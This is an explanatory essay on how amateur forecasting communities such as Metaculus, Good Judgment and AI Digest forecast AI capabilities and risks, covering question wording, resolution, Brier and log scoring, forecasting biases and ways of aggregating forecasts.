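# What role amateur forecasting communities can play in AI risk assessment and governance

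## What forecasting communities are and why AI policy turns to them

A forecasting community is a group of people, mostly unpaid, who publish probabilities on shared questions and receive scores once the outcomes are known. These groups forecast elections, wars, epidemics and developments in artificial intelligence, such as what score the best model will reach on a particular test by December or whether a government will block a release. Most of their forecasts are public, and many of the groups let anyone contribute.

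Officials have reason to be interested in forecasting because the abilities of the best AI systems change from month to month, while evidence of harm takes much longer to collect and a major law takes years to pass. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may bring in a rule that does nothing or does damage, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. Either way, the decision rests partly on a guess about what AI systems will be able to do some years from now.

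The people with the best information for that guess work at the AI developers. They know what went into the training data, which safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests, and they can use systems more capable than anything the public has. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for keeping much of this private, including intellectual property and security, but this leaves officials without it. Developers also have a financial interest in what others expect from AI, because predicting rapid progress helps them raise capital and predicting small risks helps them when dealing with regulators.

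Outside experts may have less at stake, but they disagree widely, so the answer an official gets depends heavily on which expert they consult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, gives an example from a 2025 survey. Experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. More information does not reliably close such gaps. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often come to very different conclusions about timing and risk.

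A forecasting community offers numerical forecasts that anyone can inspect, from people whose earlier forecasts are on record. People working on official assessments have begun to seek such forecasts. For the 2026 edition of their assessment, Bengio and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to add explicit forecasts of AI capabilities. Sarma and colleagues suggest that funders support forecasting tournaments on the milestones between present systems and general human-level AI.

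### The kinds of community

Metaculus, which a physicist and an astrophysicist helped to found, is the standard example of an open platform. Anyone can sign up, state a probability, argue for it in the comments and propose new questions. Its competitions are generally open to people worldwide from the age of 13. The usual reward is recognition. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* lists medals for accuracy, useful comments and writing good questions, with gold for the top 1%. Some contests also pay money. The Metaculus Cup runs three times a year, and the organisers announced it with a prize pool of $5,000. Under the rules in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's share of a tournament's pool grows with the square of their total score, so someone with twice the total wins four times the money. The squaring is meant to reward people who answer every question and answer early.

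Good Judgment Open runs themed forecasting tournaments in which volunteers compete for a place on the leaderboard. It is the public site of Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a large research programme on geopolitical forecasting. The company may invite the most accurate volunteers to join its superforecasters, a group selected for top accuracy in past tournaments who do paid work for its clients.

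Forecasters on Manifold use play money to buy shares in "yes" or "no", and the going price serves as the probability. Any user can open a market on almost anything, and the same user usually decides how it came out. This lets Manifold quickly cover a new AI model or a rumour about one, but it also makes the quality of the questions uneven.

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters who choose their colleagues by track record. The group became known on a platform run by a Georgetown University research centre, and it has since taken commissions and published joint estimates, including one of the risk of catastrophe from AI. A large platform has more people, but most of them will spend a few minutes on a question that a team this size can argue over for hours.

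The open survey is the simplest form. AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, invites anyone to forecast the coming year in AI and ranks the respondents when the year is over. In the 2026 edition, people could choose which questions to answer, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 421 respondents to the 2025 edition. Most came through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter, and they were far from a cross-section of the public. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. Sarma and colleagues worry that participants in forecasting platforms and markets may similarly lean towards a particular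 type of technologist.

### Markets, expert surveys and polls

Three other sources of numbers about AI look similar to forecasting communities but work differently. On a real-money market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, traders bet cash. That gives them a reason to be right, but it ties up their capital until the question settles, which makes a question about 2040 unattractive. Sarma and colleagues point out that somebody with a stake in an AI company might also bet to move a thinly traded price and influence the public story about AI, because they could gain more from that than they would lose on the bet. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that its own forecasters stake nothing. They can forecast events in 2040 without tying up money, though they also lose little if they are careless.

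In an expert survey, the organisers choose respondents for what they know. The main running example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). LEAP also puts its questions to superforecasters and members of the public, so its results show how much the answers depend on who is asked. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) was whether, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

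Opinion polls measure what people think or feel, so no later event can prove the answers wrong. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that 59% of respondents worldwide said in 2025 that AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. Forecasters can still predict the result of a poll, and that prediction can be checked. AI Digest, for instance, asked its respondents what percentage of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025.

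### Who counts as an amateur

For policy purposes, an amateur forecaster is someone who forecasts AI, but not as part of a job at an AI developer or an official assessment body. A domain expert is someone whom others consult for knowledge of the subject rather than for a forecasting record. Neither definition depends on how well the person forecasts. The case for taking amateurs seriously goes back to the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who founded the Good Judgment Project. According to Metaculus, his work found that amateurs' pooled forecasts could beat those of professional intelligence analysts with access to classified material. Metaculus adds that strong forecasters come from all sorts of backgrounds, that their skill tends to last, and that practice with regular feedback improves it.

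The boundary between amateur and expert is blurred. Epoch AI found that 73% of the AI Digest respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, although four-fifths of those had five years or less. Ajeya Cotra, who ranked third, researches AI forecasting and built what Sarma and colleagues call the most influential model for estimating AI timelines from computing power. It would be odd to call Cotra an amateur in the everyday sense, but a volunteer survey collected Cotra's forecast and scored it by the same rule as the forecasts of several hundred people with much weaker credentials.

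Knowing how language models work and knowing how to estimate the probability of an uncertain event are separate skills. A person can have either, both or neither, so "amateurs against experts" is often the wrong comparison. Sarma and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which skill matters more for forecasting general human-level AI, and that there is no empirical basis for weighting them. Forecasts of that event cannot be scored yet, but many smaller AI questions have resolved, and forecasts on those can be compared.

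### One question from posting to score

One question in the 2025 AI Digest survey was whether the cybersecurity rating under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would rise from low to medium during the year. In that 2023 document, the company rated the dangers of its own models in four risk areas, each as low, medium, high or critical.

Each respondent gave a probability forecast, a number between 0% and 100% for how likely the event was. The median answer was 60%. Someone who gives that answer expects that about six out of ten events that look this likely will happen, which is not quite the same as predicting "yes".

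On Metaculus, more people are involved in each question. A user or staff member proposes it, and moderators edit the wording and decide whether to publish it. The question then opens on a set date, and forecasters can revise their numbers until it closes. Only an administrator can take the last step, resolution, which means officially settling the question by criteria fixed in advance.

The cybersecurity question resolved "yes". OpenAI assigned the rating itself, so forecasters were predicting what a developer would say about its product as well as what the product could do. A companion question was whether the rating for persuasion, meaning a model's power to change people's minds, would rise from medium to high. OpenAI removed that category from the framework in April 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the question ended without an answer. Metaculus would annul such a question, and nobody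 would get a score for it.

The last step is scoring. The most common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and forecasters are judged on their average over many questions. The survey's median of 60% on the cybersecurity question scores 0.16, somewhat better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every question.

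Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and announces p. Their expected score, where lower is better, is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if p equals q, so they get the best expected score by announcing q. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that awards forecasters the probability they placed on whatever happened. Under that rule, a forecaster asked whether a fair die will show a six would average 0.72 points by honestly answering 17% and 0.80 by pretending to believe 5%.

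Metaculus itself uses scores built on the logarithm of the probability, which reward honesty too but come down much harder on misplaced certainty.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
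| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

A log score is better the closer it is to zero. It can get worse without limit, whereas a Brier score can never be worse than 1. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

A forecaster's result on a single question is weak evidence of skill. Someone who put 99% on the cybersecurity rise out of bravado would have scored better than everyone who thought it over and said 60%. A long record lets us check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Metaculus says that its combined community forecast is calibrated, but this is the platform's own account and covers all its subjects, not just AI.

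Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. If thirty out of a hundred questions will resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated without having separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. Their Brier score is 0.21, and they can't lower it much unless they make that distinction.

Whether 0.21 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were and what others would have predicted. In *Predictions as Public Works Project*, a post on behalf of the Metaculus staff, Chevalier asks, "accurate compared to what other forecast?" In AI policy, the comparison is with the forecasts officials can already get from experts and developers, so the first question is whether a community adds anything to them. The second is how much a policymaker should rely on the community's forecast when deciding, say, whether to delay the release of a model.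 Most ministers are new to forecasting, and Chevalier concedes that newcomers "do not know what to do with a 75% forecast".

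## How questions about AI are written and settled

The meaning of a 75% forecast depends on how the question is worded. Ministers have broad worries, such as that AI models could help novices make weapons, and nobody can score a forecast on anything that broad. The question writer has to turn the worry into an event with a date, a measure and a named source that will publish the result. Each choice makes the question easier to settle but moves it further from what the minister wanted to know.

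### From a worry to a question

Researchers have applied this process to the worry about novices and weapons. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in 2025 to test whether language models help novices with laboratory work. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts of the result from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

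Active Site first had to replace the weapon with something novices could safely make. It chose three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and getting human cells to produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. These tasks leave out much of what an attacker would need to do, such as choosing a dangerous pathogen and releasing it. The trial also supplied all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

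"Help" was then measured as the difference between the percentage of novices who completed all three tasks with the internet and language models and the percentage who did so with the internet alone. By this measure, someone who mastered two tasks with a model's help but ran out of time on the third counts as a failure.

The trial determined the date and source for settling the question. Its 153 participants had eight weeks and used models available in summer 2025, so the result describes those models, not the ones an official must make decisions about a year later. Forecasters also relied on a single organisation to run the trial well and publish the results.

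The trial settled the question clearly. Of the novices with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had models, and the difference was not statistically significant. The median forecasts had been 12% without models and 27% with them. Yet the result barely changed forecasts of the danger itself. Parry and colleagues had also asked how likely a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. After seeing the trial's results, 30 of the 65 people who answered again kept their number, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a later trial in which models made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median was 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that the trial measured something relevant to an outbreak, but that even a large change in laboratory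 skill would change the risk much less.

"Will AI help novices make biological weapons by the end of 2027?" would be a bad follow-up question. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same events could answer 5% and 95%, because one counts only a finished weapon and the other counts a chatbot explaining a page of a textbook. There is also no stated source for settling the question, and the people most likely to know the answer would keep it secret.

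A better version would be: *Active Site may repeat its 2025 trial with at least 150 novices and models released in 2027. If it publishes the results by 30 June 2028, will the share who complete all three tasks be at least 10 percentage points higher with models than with the internet alone? If it publishes no such trial by then, moderators will annul the question.*

The last sentence of that version annuls the question if there is no new trial. If a missing trial counted as "no" instead, a forecast of 10% could mean either that forecasters think models are of little use to novices or that they doubt anyone will pay for another trial. Annulment keeps the forecast about the models, but officials may never get an answer.

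*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that draft questions from news articles and company forecasts, add precise criteria, and check the results for ambiguity and triviality. Only 1,499 of 14,073 drafts passed. An expert forecaster then settled 100 of those by hand and had to annul three, two because the named source did not publish the required data and one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulment, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. However, their questions ran for three months at most, and a source has far more time to change when the question is about AI in 2030.

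### When the source changes

The persuasion question in AI Digest's 2025 survey went unanswered because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category less than three months after the survey closed. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three areas of risk. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. Because nobody was going to publish a persuasion rating, the survey's median forecast of 40% could not be scored.

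The same revision put a second question in doubt. The old framework had a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while the new one tracks only biological and chemical threats. In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) expected in *AI 2025 Forecasts* to leave this question unsettled too, but the organisers eventually settled it as "yes". Epoch AI argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard, which a model met if it gave people with basic scientific training meaningfully better help in creating such a threat. That reading is reasonable, but the organisers had not expected to be able to make that judgement. According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland was in charge of those decisions and the scoring method, so he promised to stay anonymous on the leaderboard.

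Question writers can guard against a source changing its categories by naming a second source, or a person who will decide whether a new category is close enough to the old one. Naming a person allows more questions to be settled, but forecasters then also have to predict that person's judgement.

### When a person or a panel stands in for the event

Some questions about AI can't be settled by checking an official source. For example, no agency certifies artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its organisers asked them whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent machines, would affirm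 that AGI exists. It is much easier to find out what Bostrom thinks than to get experts to agree on a definition. But the forecast then depends on Bostrom's standard for AGI as well as on the technology, so two people who expect the same machines could give different answers because they disagree about what would meet his standard.

LEAP's organisers wrote a question that a panel would settle, rather than one person. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would then say each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first version of the report, in November 2025, presented this expected share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

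Critics pointed out that the share of a panel expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance of happening, and expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it does and 15% if it doesn't. Their best estimate of the share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%, more than twice the probability they give rapid progress. Nobody can work back from the 21.5% to the 10% without knowing how the expert thinks the panel would vote in each case.

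The phrase "best match" caused a second problem. The slow scenario already included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Because there were only three scenarios, someone who expected much less than that still had to count that outcome as slow progress.

The institute's researchers argued that the forecasts can be scored because anyone can count the panel's votes, even though people may well disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. They also argued that this was one question out of 18 and that the report's main findings had other support. But they accepted the criticism of the wording, and by early December had corrected both the report and its announcement. Both now describe 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

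The correction could not fix answers based on a misreading of the question, which ran to more than three pages, mostly describing the scenarios. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it, and nobody knows how many others did. The 23% is therefore weak evidence of how the panel will vote, and even weaker evidence of how likely rapid progress is.

### Benchmarks and harms

Questions about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare their models, avoid most of these difficulties. The result is a number, and someone usually publishes it soon after a model comes out. All five benchmark questions in the 2025 survey got an answer, although Epoch AI's account shows that the organisers had to accept some compromises:

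- On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, a July update changed most of the tasks, and about a tenth of them rely on live data from the web.
- The final score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, covered only five of the seven tasks.
- On the mathematics test FrontierMath, respondents saw a starting score of about 25%, which came from OpenAI's own testing of its o3 model. Epoch AI's tests put the same model at about 19%, and Epoch AI's tests also supplied the final score.

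Developers also choose which scores to publish. Some respondents gave low forecasts for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, because they thought companies would avoid advertising a dangerous skill. Still, problems like these typically change a result by a few points and leave little doubt that models have improved.

Questions about harm take much more work to settle. To decide whether AI caused an epidemic, investigators would have to trace where the outbreak began and then work out what a model had contributed. Parry and colleagues avoided the second step, since their outbreak question covers any human-caused release, accidental or deliberate, whether or not anyone used AI. That makes the question easier to settle, but a laboratory accident unrelated to AI would count as a "yes". Investigators would still have to trace the outbreak's origin, which scientists can argue about for years.

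Forecasters also have less data on harms than on benchmarks. For a benchmark, they can extrapolate from earlier scores, and Epoch AI suspects that the survey's respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they lacked such data. But asking only about benchmarks would be a mistake. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's tasks are much tidier than real AI research, so a high score does not mean that AI can automate that research. An official who wants to know about the danger needs some questions that will be hard to settle, and should expect a few of them to fail.

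### Questions that can close early

Many AI questions have the form "Will this happen by 2030?" They can settle "yes" on any day, but most can settle "no" only at the deadline. Anyone who checks the record before then will find some of the "yes" results and none of the "no" results. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that checking early can make perfect forecasts look wrong.

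Suppose that forecasters give a 20% probability to each of 100 events with a one-year deadline and 100 events with a five-year deadline, and that 20% is right. After a year, 20 of the first group have happened and 80 have not. If the events in the second group are spread evenly over the five years, four have happened and the other 96 questions are still open. Of the 104 questions settled so far, 24 were settled because the event happened. That is a rate of 23%, so the forecasts appear to have been too low.

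Lehmann looked for this bias on Metaculus, using all the settled yes-or-no questions available in August 2024, which covered 2,018 events and 435,259 forecasts. Only 35 of the events had a scheduled resolution date after the data collection. One was the Taliban's capture of the presidential palace in Kabul, which happened in 2021, although the question's deadline was September 2026. Including those 35 events raised the rate at which events occurred, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if it has already settled. Metaculus adjusts for the bias in its public track record.

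A shift of 1.47 points is small, but long-running questions, which are common in AI forecasting, made up under 2% of that sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes one example, a study in which 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters considered thirteen scenarios for what language models might become able to do. Most of them seriously misjudged when AI would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. They expected it after 2030, and o3 did it by April 2025. But an error in the other direction, such as expecting a capability in 2035 that arrives in 2045, can't be detected until 2035, so a count of errors taken before then will include only the capabilities that came early.

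Early closing can also distort forecasts. Metaculus awards scores as soon as a question settles. If a question can settle early only by the event happening, a forecaster who is impatient for a good score has a reason to exaggerate the event's probability. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) calculate the size of this effect in *Time preference effects in forecasting*. Let q be the forecaster's real probability, e the part of q that comes from the event happening early, and r the extra weight the forecaster gives to an early score. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by announcing (q + er)/(1 + er). With q at 30%, e at 20% and r at 0.25, that is 33%. A forecaster who gives early scores no extra weight (r = 0) does best by announcing q.

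To test whether people behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 Metaculus events that had a fixed date, such as election results, with 798 that could happen at any time before a deadline. They followed the same 202 forecasters across both groups. When the true rate was 30%, the average forecast was 32.9% for scheduled events and 36.4% for unscheduled ones. They had excluded every question whose deadline had not yet passed, so the surprisingly-early bias can't explain the gap.

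Impatience may not be the full explanation either, since people who expect things to happen too soon would produce much the same pattern. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low on a limited set of questions about whether something would *not* happen, as their theory predicts. Only 2% to 3% of the forecasts were about AI, and the typical forecast was for about four months ahead. Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger distortion over longer periods. They would prefer to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and to give no scores until that date.

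The first of these two biases makes sound forecasts of AI milestones look too low, while the second leads forecasters to report numbers that are too high. Correcting for either bias requires knowing when each question was due to close and when its forecasters got their scores.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

A minister choosing a policy needs conditional forecasts as well as the overall probability of an epidemic. These give the probability of an event if another event happens or if a government adopts a policy. The Forecasting Research Institute collected several in its biosecurity study. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also took measures to stop users from tricking models into ignoring their restrictions,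 and a law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If the experts are right, these safeguards would remove most of the added risk.

The minister's decision rests on the difference between two forecasts, 1.25% and 0.4%, and no outcome can test that difference. If the government brings in the safeguards, the organisers can score only the forecast that assumed them. They have to annul the other, because nobody will see what would have happened without the safeguards. A forecaster who exaggerates the danger of doing nothing therefore gets no bad score for it when the government acts. A long record on other conditional questions could show whether a group is generally good at them, but not whether its annulled forecast was right.

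Even two accurate conditional forecasts can mislead. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of an American election. A bad economy may help the opposition to win and then continue after the vote, so that an opposition victory predicts a bad economy without causing it. AI policy has the same problem, because governments are more likely to pass a law when they already see danger. The following invented figures describe a law that halves the risk of an epidemic in every case:

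| How the models turn out | Chance of this | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 50% | 90% | 2% | 1% |
| Mostly harmless | 50% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A forecaster who knew all these numbers would correctly put the risk at 0.91% if the law passes and 0.38% if it does not. A minister who thought the law caused the difference between those forecasts would reject it.

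One way to reduce the problem is to make the condition more specific, for example by asking about the law separately for dangerous and harmless models. But ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which Alexander thinks would be absurd to ask people about but only somewhat expensive to ask AI forecasters about. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing forecasts of this sort in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and score the forecasts for both branches. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than the game. Good results in the game would show that a forecaster can separate a policy's effects from the circumstances that led to it, but a minister would still have to take the estimate for a particular law on trust.

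## How many individual guesses become one forecast

A platform may collect anywhere from three to several thousand answers to a question, but an official wants a single number. The platform combines the answers into one published number, called an aggregate forecast. Its accuracy depends partly on the forecasters and partly on the formula used to combine their answers. Most of the evidence on both comes from geopolitics, because US intelligence funded four years of forecasting experiments in that field.

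### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five university-based teams answered the same questions about politics and economics, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and competed for the lowest Brier score. By the time ACE ended in 2015, more than 25,000 forecasters had made well over a million predictions (Schoemaker and Tetlock, *Superforecasting*, 2016). The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock launched with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin each year.

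The project's researchers also used the tournament to run experiments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and 199 questions. The first year started with 2,246 volunteers and the second with 1,648. Everyone needed a bachelor's degree to enter, almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men, so they were not a cross-section of the public. Those who answered at least 25 questions got $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, however accurate they were.

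In the second year, some people forecast alone and others worked in teams of up to 15, sharing news articles and criticising each other's reasoning on a website. About half of each group took a 45-minute training module that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates where they could find them, and to watch for overconfidence. The 60 most accurate forecasters of the first year, roughly the top 2%, became the first superforecasters and worked in five teams of 12.

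The table gives these groups' average Brier scores for forecasts made at different stages between a question's opening and closing. Mellers and colleagues added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the usual score on a yes-or-no question. Answering 50% every time therefore scores 0.5.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
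| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the scores of people working alone by about 8% (lower is better), and teamwork without training lowered scores by 18%. Trained teams scored 28% lower than untrained individuals, and superforecasters scored about a third lower than trained teams. The 8% gain from training is small, but it came from a single 45-minute session at the start of a forecasting year.

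The superforecasters' scores did not drift back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the first year's results had been luck. This is good evidence of skill, but it is harder to say how much of their lead came from ability. Mellers and colleagues put all 60 into elite teams, so nobody knows how well the same people would have done in ordinary ones. They also worked harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that, among 743 participants, cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy, but so did the time people spent on a question and how often they revised their answers. A later chapter, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), calls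 frequent updating the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy.

That is a problem for AI surveys that people answer only once. AI Digest's respondents could not change their forecasts when a new model came out in the spring. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

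Superforecasters were better calibrated than the other groups, but Mellers and colleagues trace most of their advantage to telling likely events from unlikely ones. They show this by splitting the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability

Variability depends only on how often the events happen. Discrimination (which the paper calls "resolution", though not in the sense of settling a question) measures the extent to which events a forecaster rates as likely happen more often than the rest. Someone who answers 30% to all of a hundred questions, thirty of which settle "yes", shows no discrimination, so they score 0.21 on the usual Brier scale. A second forecaster gives 10% to fifty of the questions, five of which settle "yes", and 50% to the other fifty, 25 of which settle "yes". The second forecaster is no better calibrated, but discrimination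 of 0.04 lowers their score to 0.17.

None of this protects forecasters from surprises. In September 2011 the organisers asked whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the share of earlier four-month periods with such a clash, and lowered their numbers over the following weeks. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One rare event can make the better method look worse, so a group's record on rare events means little until it covers many of them.

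The average question in the Good Judgment Project was open for 102 days. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were still more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. However, 300 days is a short time for an official who has to plan for AI in 2030.

### From three answers to one

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%. The obvious way to combine them is to take the mean, which is 30%. The median, or middle answer, is 20%.

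The geometric mean of odds takes more steps to calculate. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so the three answers become 1/9, 1/4 and 3/2. Multiplying them gives 1/24, and the cube root of that is 0.347. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability of 0.347/1.347 = 25.7%.

Any of these rules can give some forecasters more weight than others. If the forecaster who said 60% has the best record and counts twice, the mean rises to 37.5%. The geometric mean of odds becomes the fourth root of 1/9 × 1/4 × 3/2 × 3/2, which is 1/2, or a probability of 33.3%.

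Extremising then pushes the aggregate away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than one. An exponent of 1.5 changes the unweighted odds of 0.347 to 0.204, a probability of 17%.

| Rule | Aggregate | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25.7% | 0.55 | 0.07 |
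| The same, with the 60% answer counted twice | 33.3% | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| The same, unweighted, extremised with exponent 1.5 | 17% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The median is the least affected by extreme answers. If the highest answer were 95% instead of 60%, because of a typing error or a grudge, the median would still be 20%. But it would also stay at 20% if that forecaster said 95% because they knew something the others didn't. The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness, since a single answer of 0% makes it zero regardless of the other answers. Metaculus prevents this with a floor of 0.1%.

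When probabilities are small, the rule for combining forecasts can matter more than who the forecasters are. If three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, the mean is 3.4%, the median is 0.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.2%. An official who reads that "forecasters say 3%" should ask which rule produced the number, because in this example two of the three people think the risk is at least thirty times smaller.

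The Good Judgment Project tried many ways of combining forecasts and did best with a fairly simple one. Its researchers took the geometric mean of the odds, giving less weight to older forecasts and more to forecasters who had a good record or put in more effort, and then raised the result to an exponent estimated from the data. Mellers and colleagues report that this beat the simple mean of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%, though the gain may be partly due to better forecasters.

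A prediction market weights traders' guesses by how much money they bet. Correct guesses leave traders with more to bet next time, and wrong ones leave them with less. According to Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026), Theis Ingerslev Jensen and co-authors found that about 3% of traders produced the accuracy that people credit to the crowd.

### When extremising helps

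Extremising makes an averaged forecast more confident, to correct for the way averaging can underweight evidence that forecasters hold separately. Suppose two forecasters start at even odds on whether a company will release a model this month. One then sees a job advert and the other hears about a test run. Each clue alone justifies a forecast of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the clues are independent, together they justify odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is 84%. Averaging the two forecasts still gives 70%, because neither person has counted the other's clue. Extremising the average with an exponent of 2 gives the correct 84%.

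If both forecasters had heard about the same test run, 70% would be right and extremising would make the forecast overconfident. This is a real danger with AI questions, where many forecasters follow the same benchmark charts and the same few commentators. Mellers and colleagues explain that the Good Judgment Project's formula allows for this because the exponent can also come out below one, which pulls the aggregate back towards 50%.

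The formula can go badly wrong on rare disasters. Raising odds to a power assumes a starting point of 50%, the probability before anyone has seen evidence. Suppose the right starting point is 1%, and two forecasters with independent clues have each moved up to 5%. Together, their clues justify about 22%. Extremising with an exponent of 2 instead turns the 5% into 0.3%, below the 1% they started from, even though both clues were evidence for the disaster.

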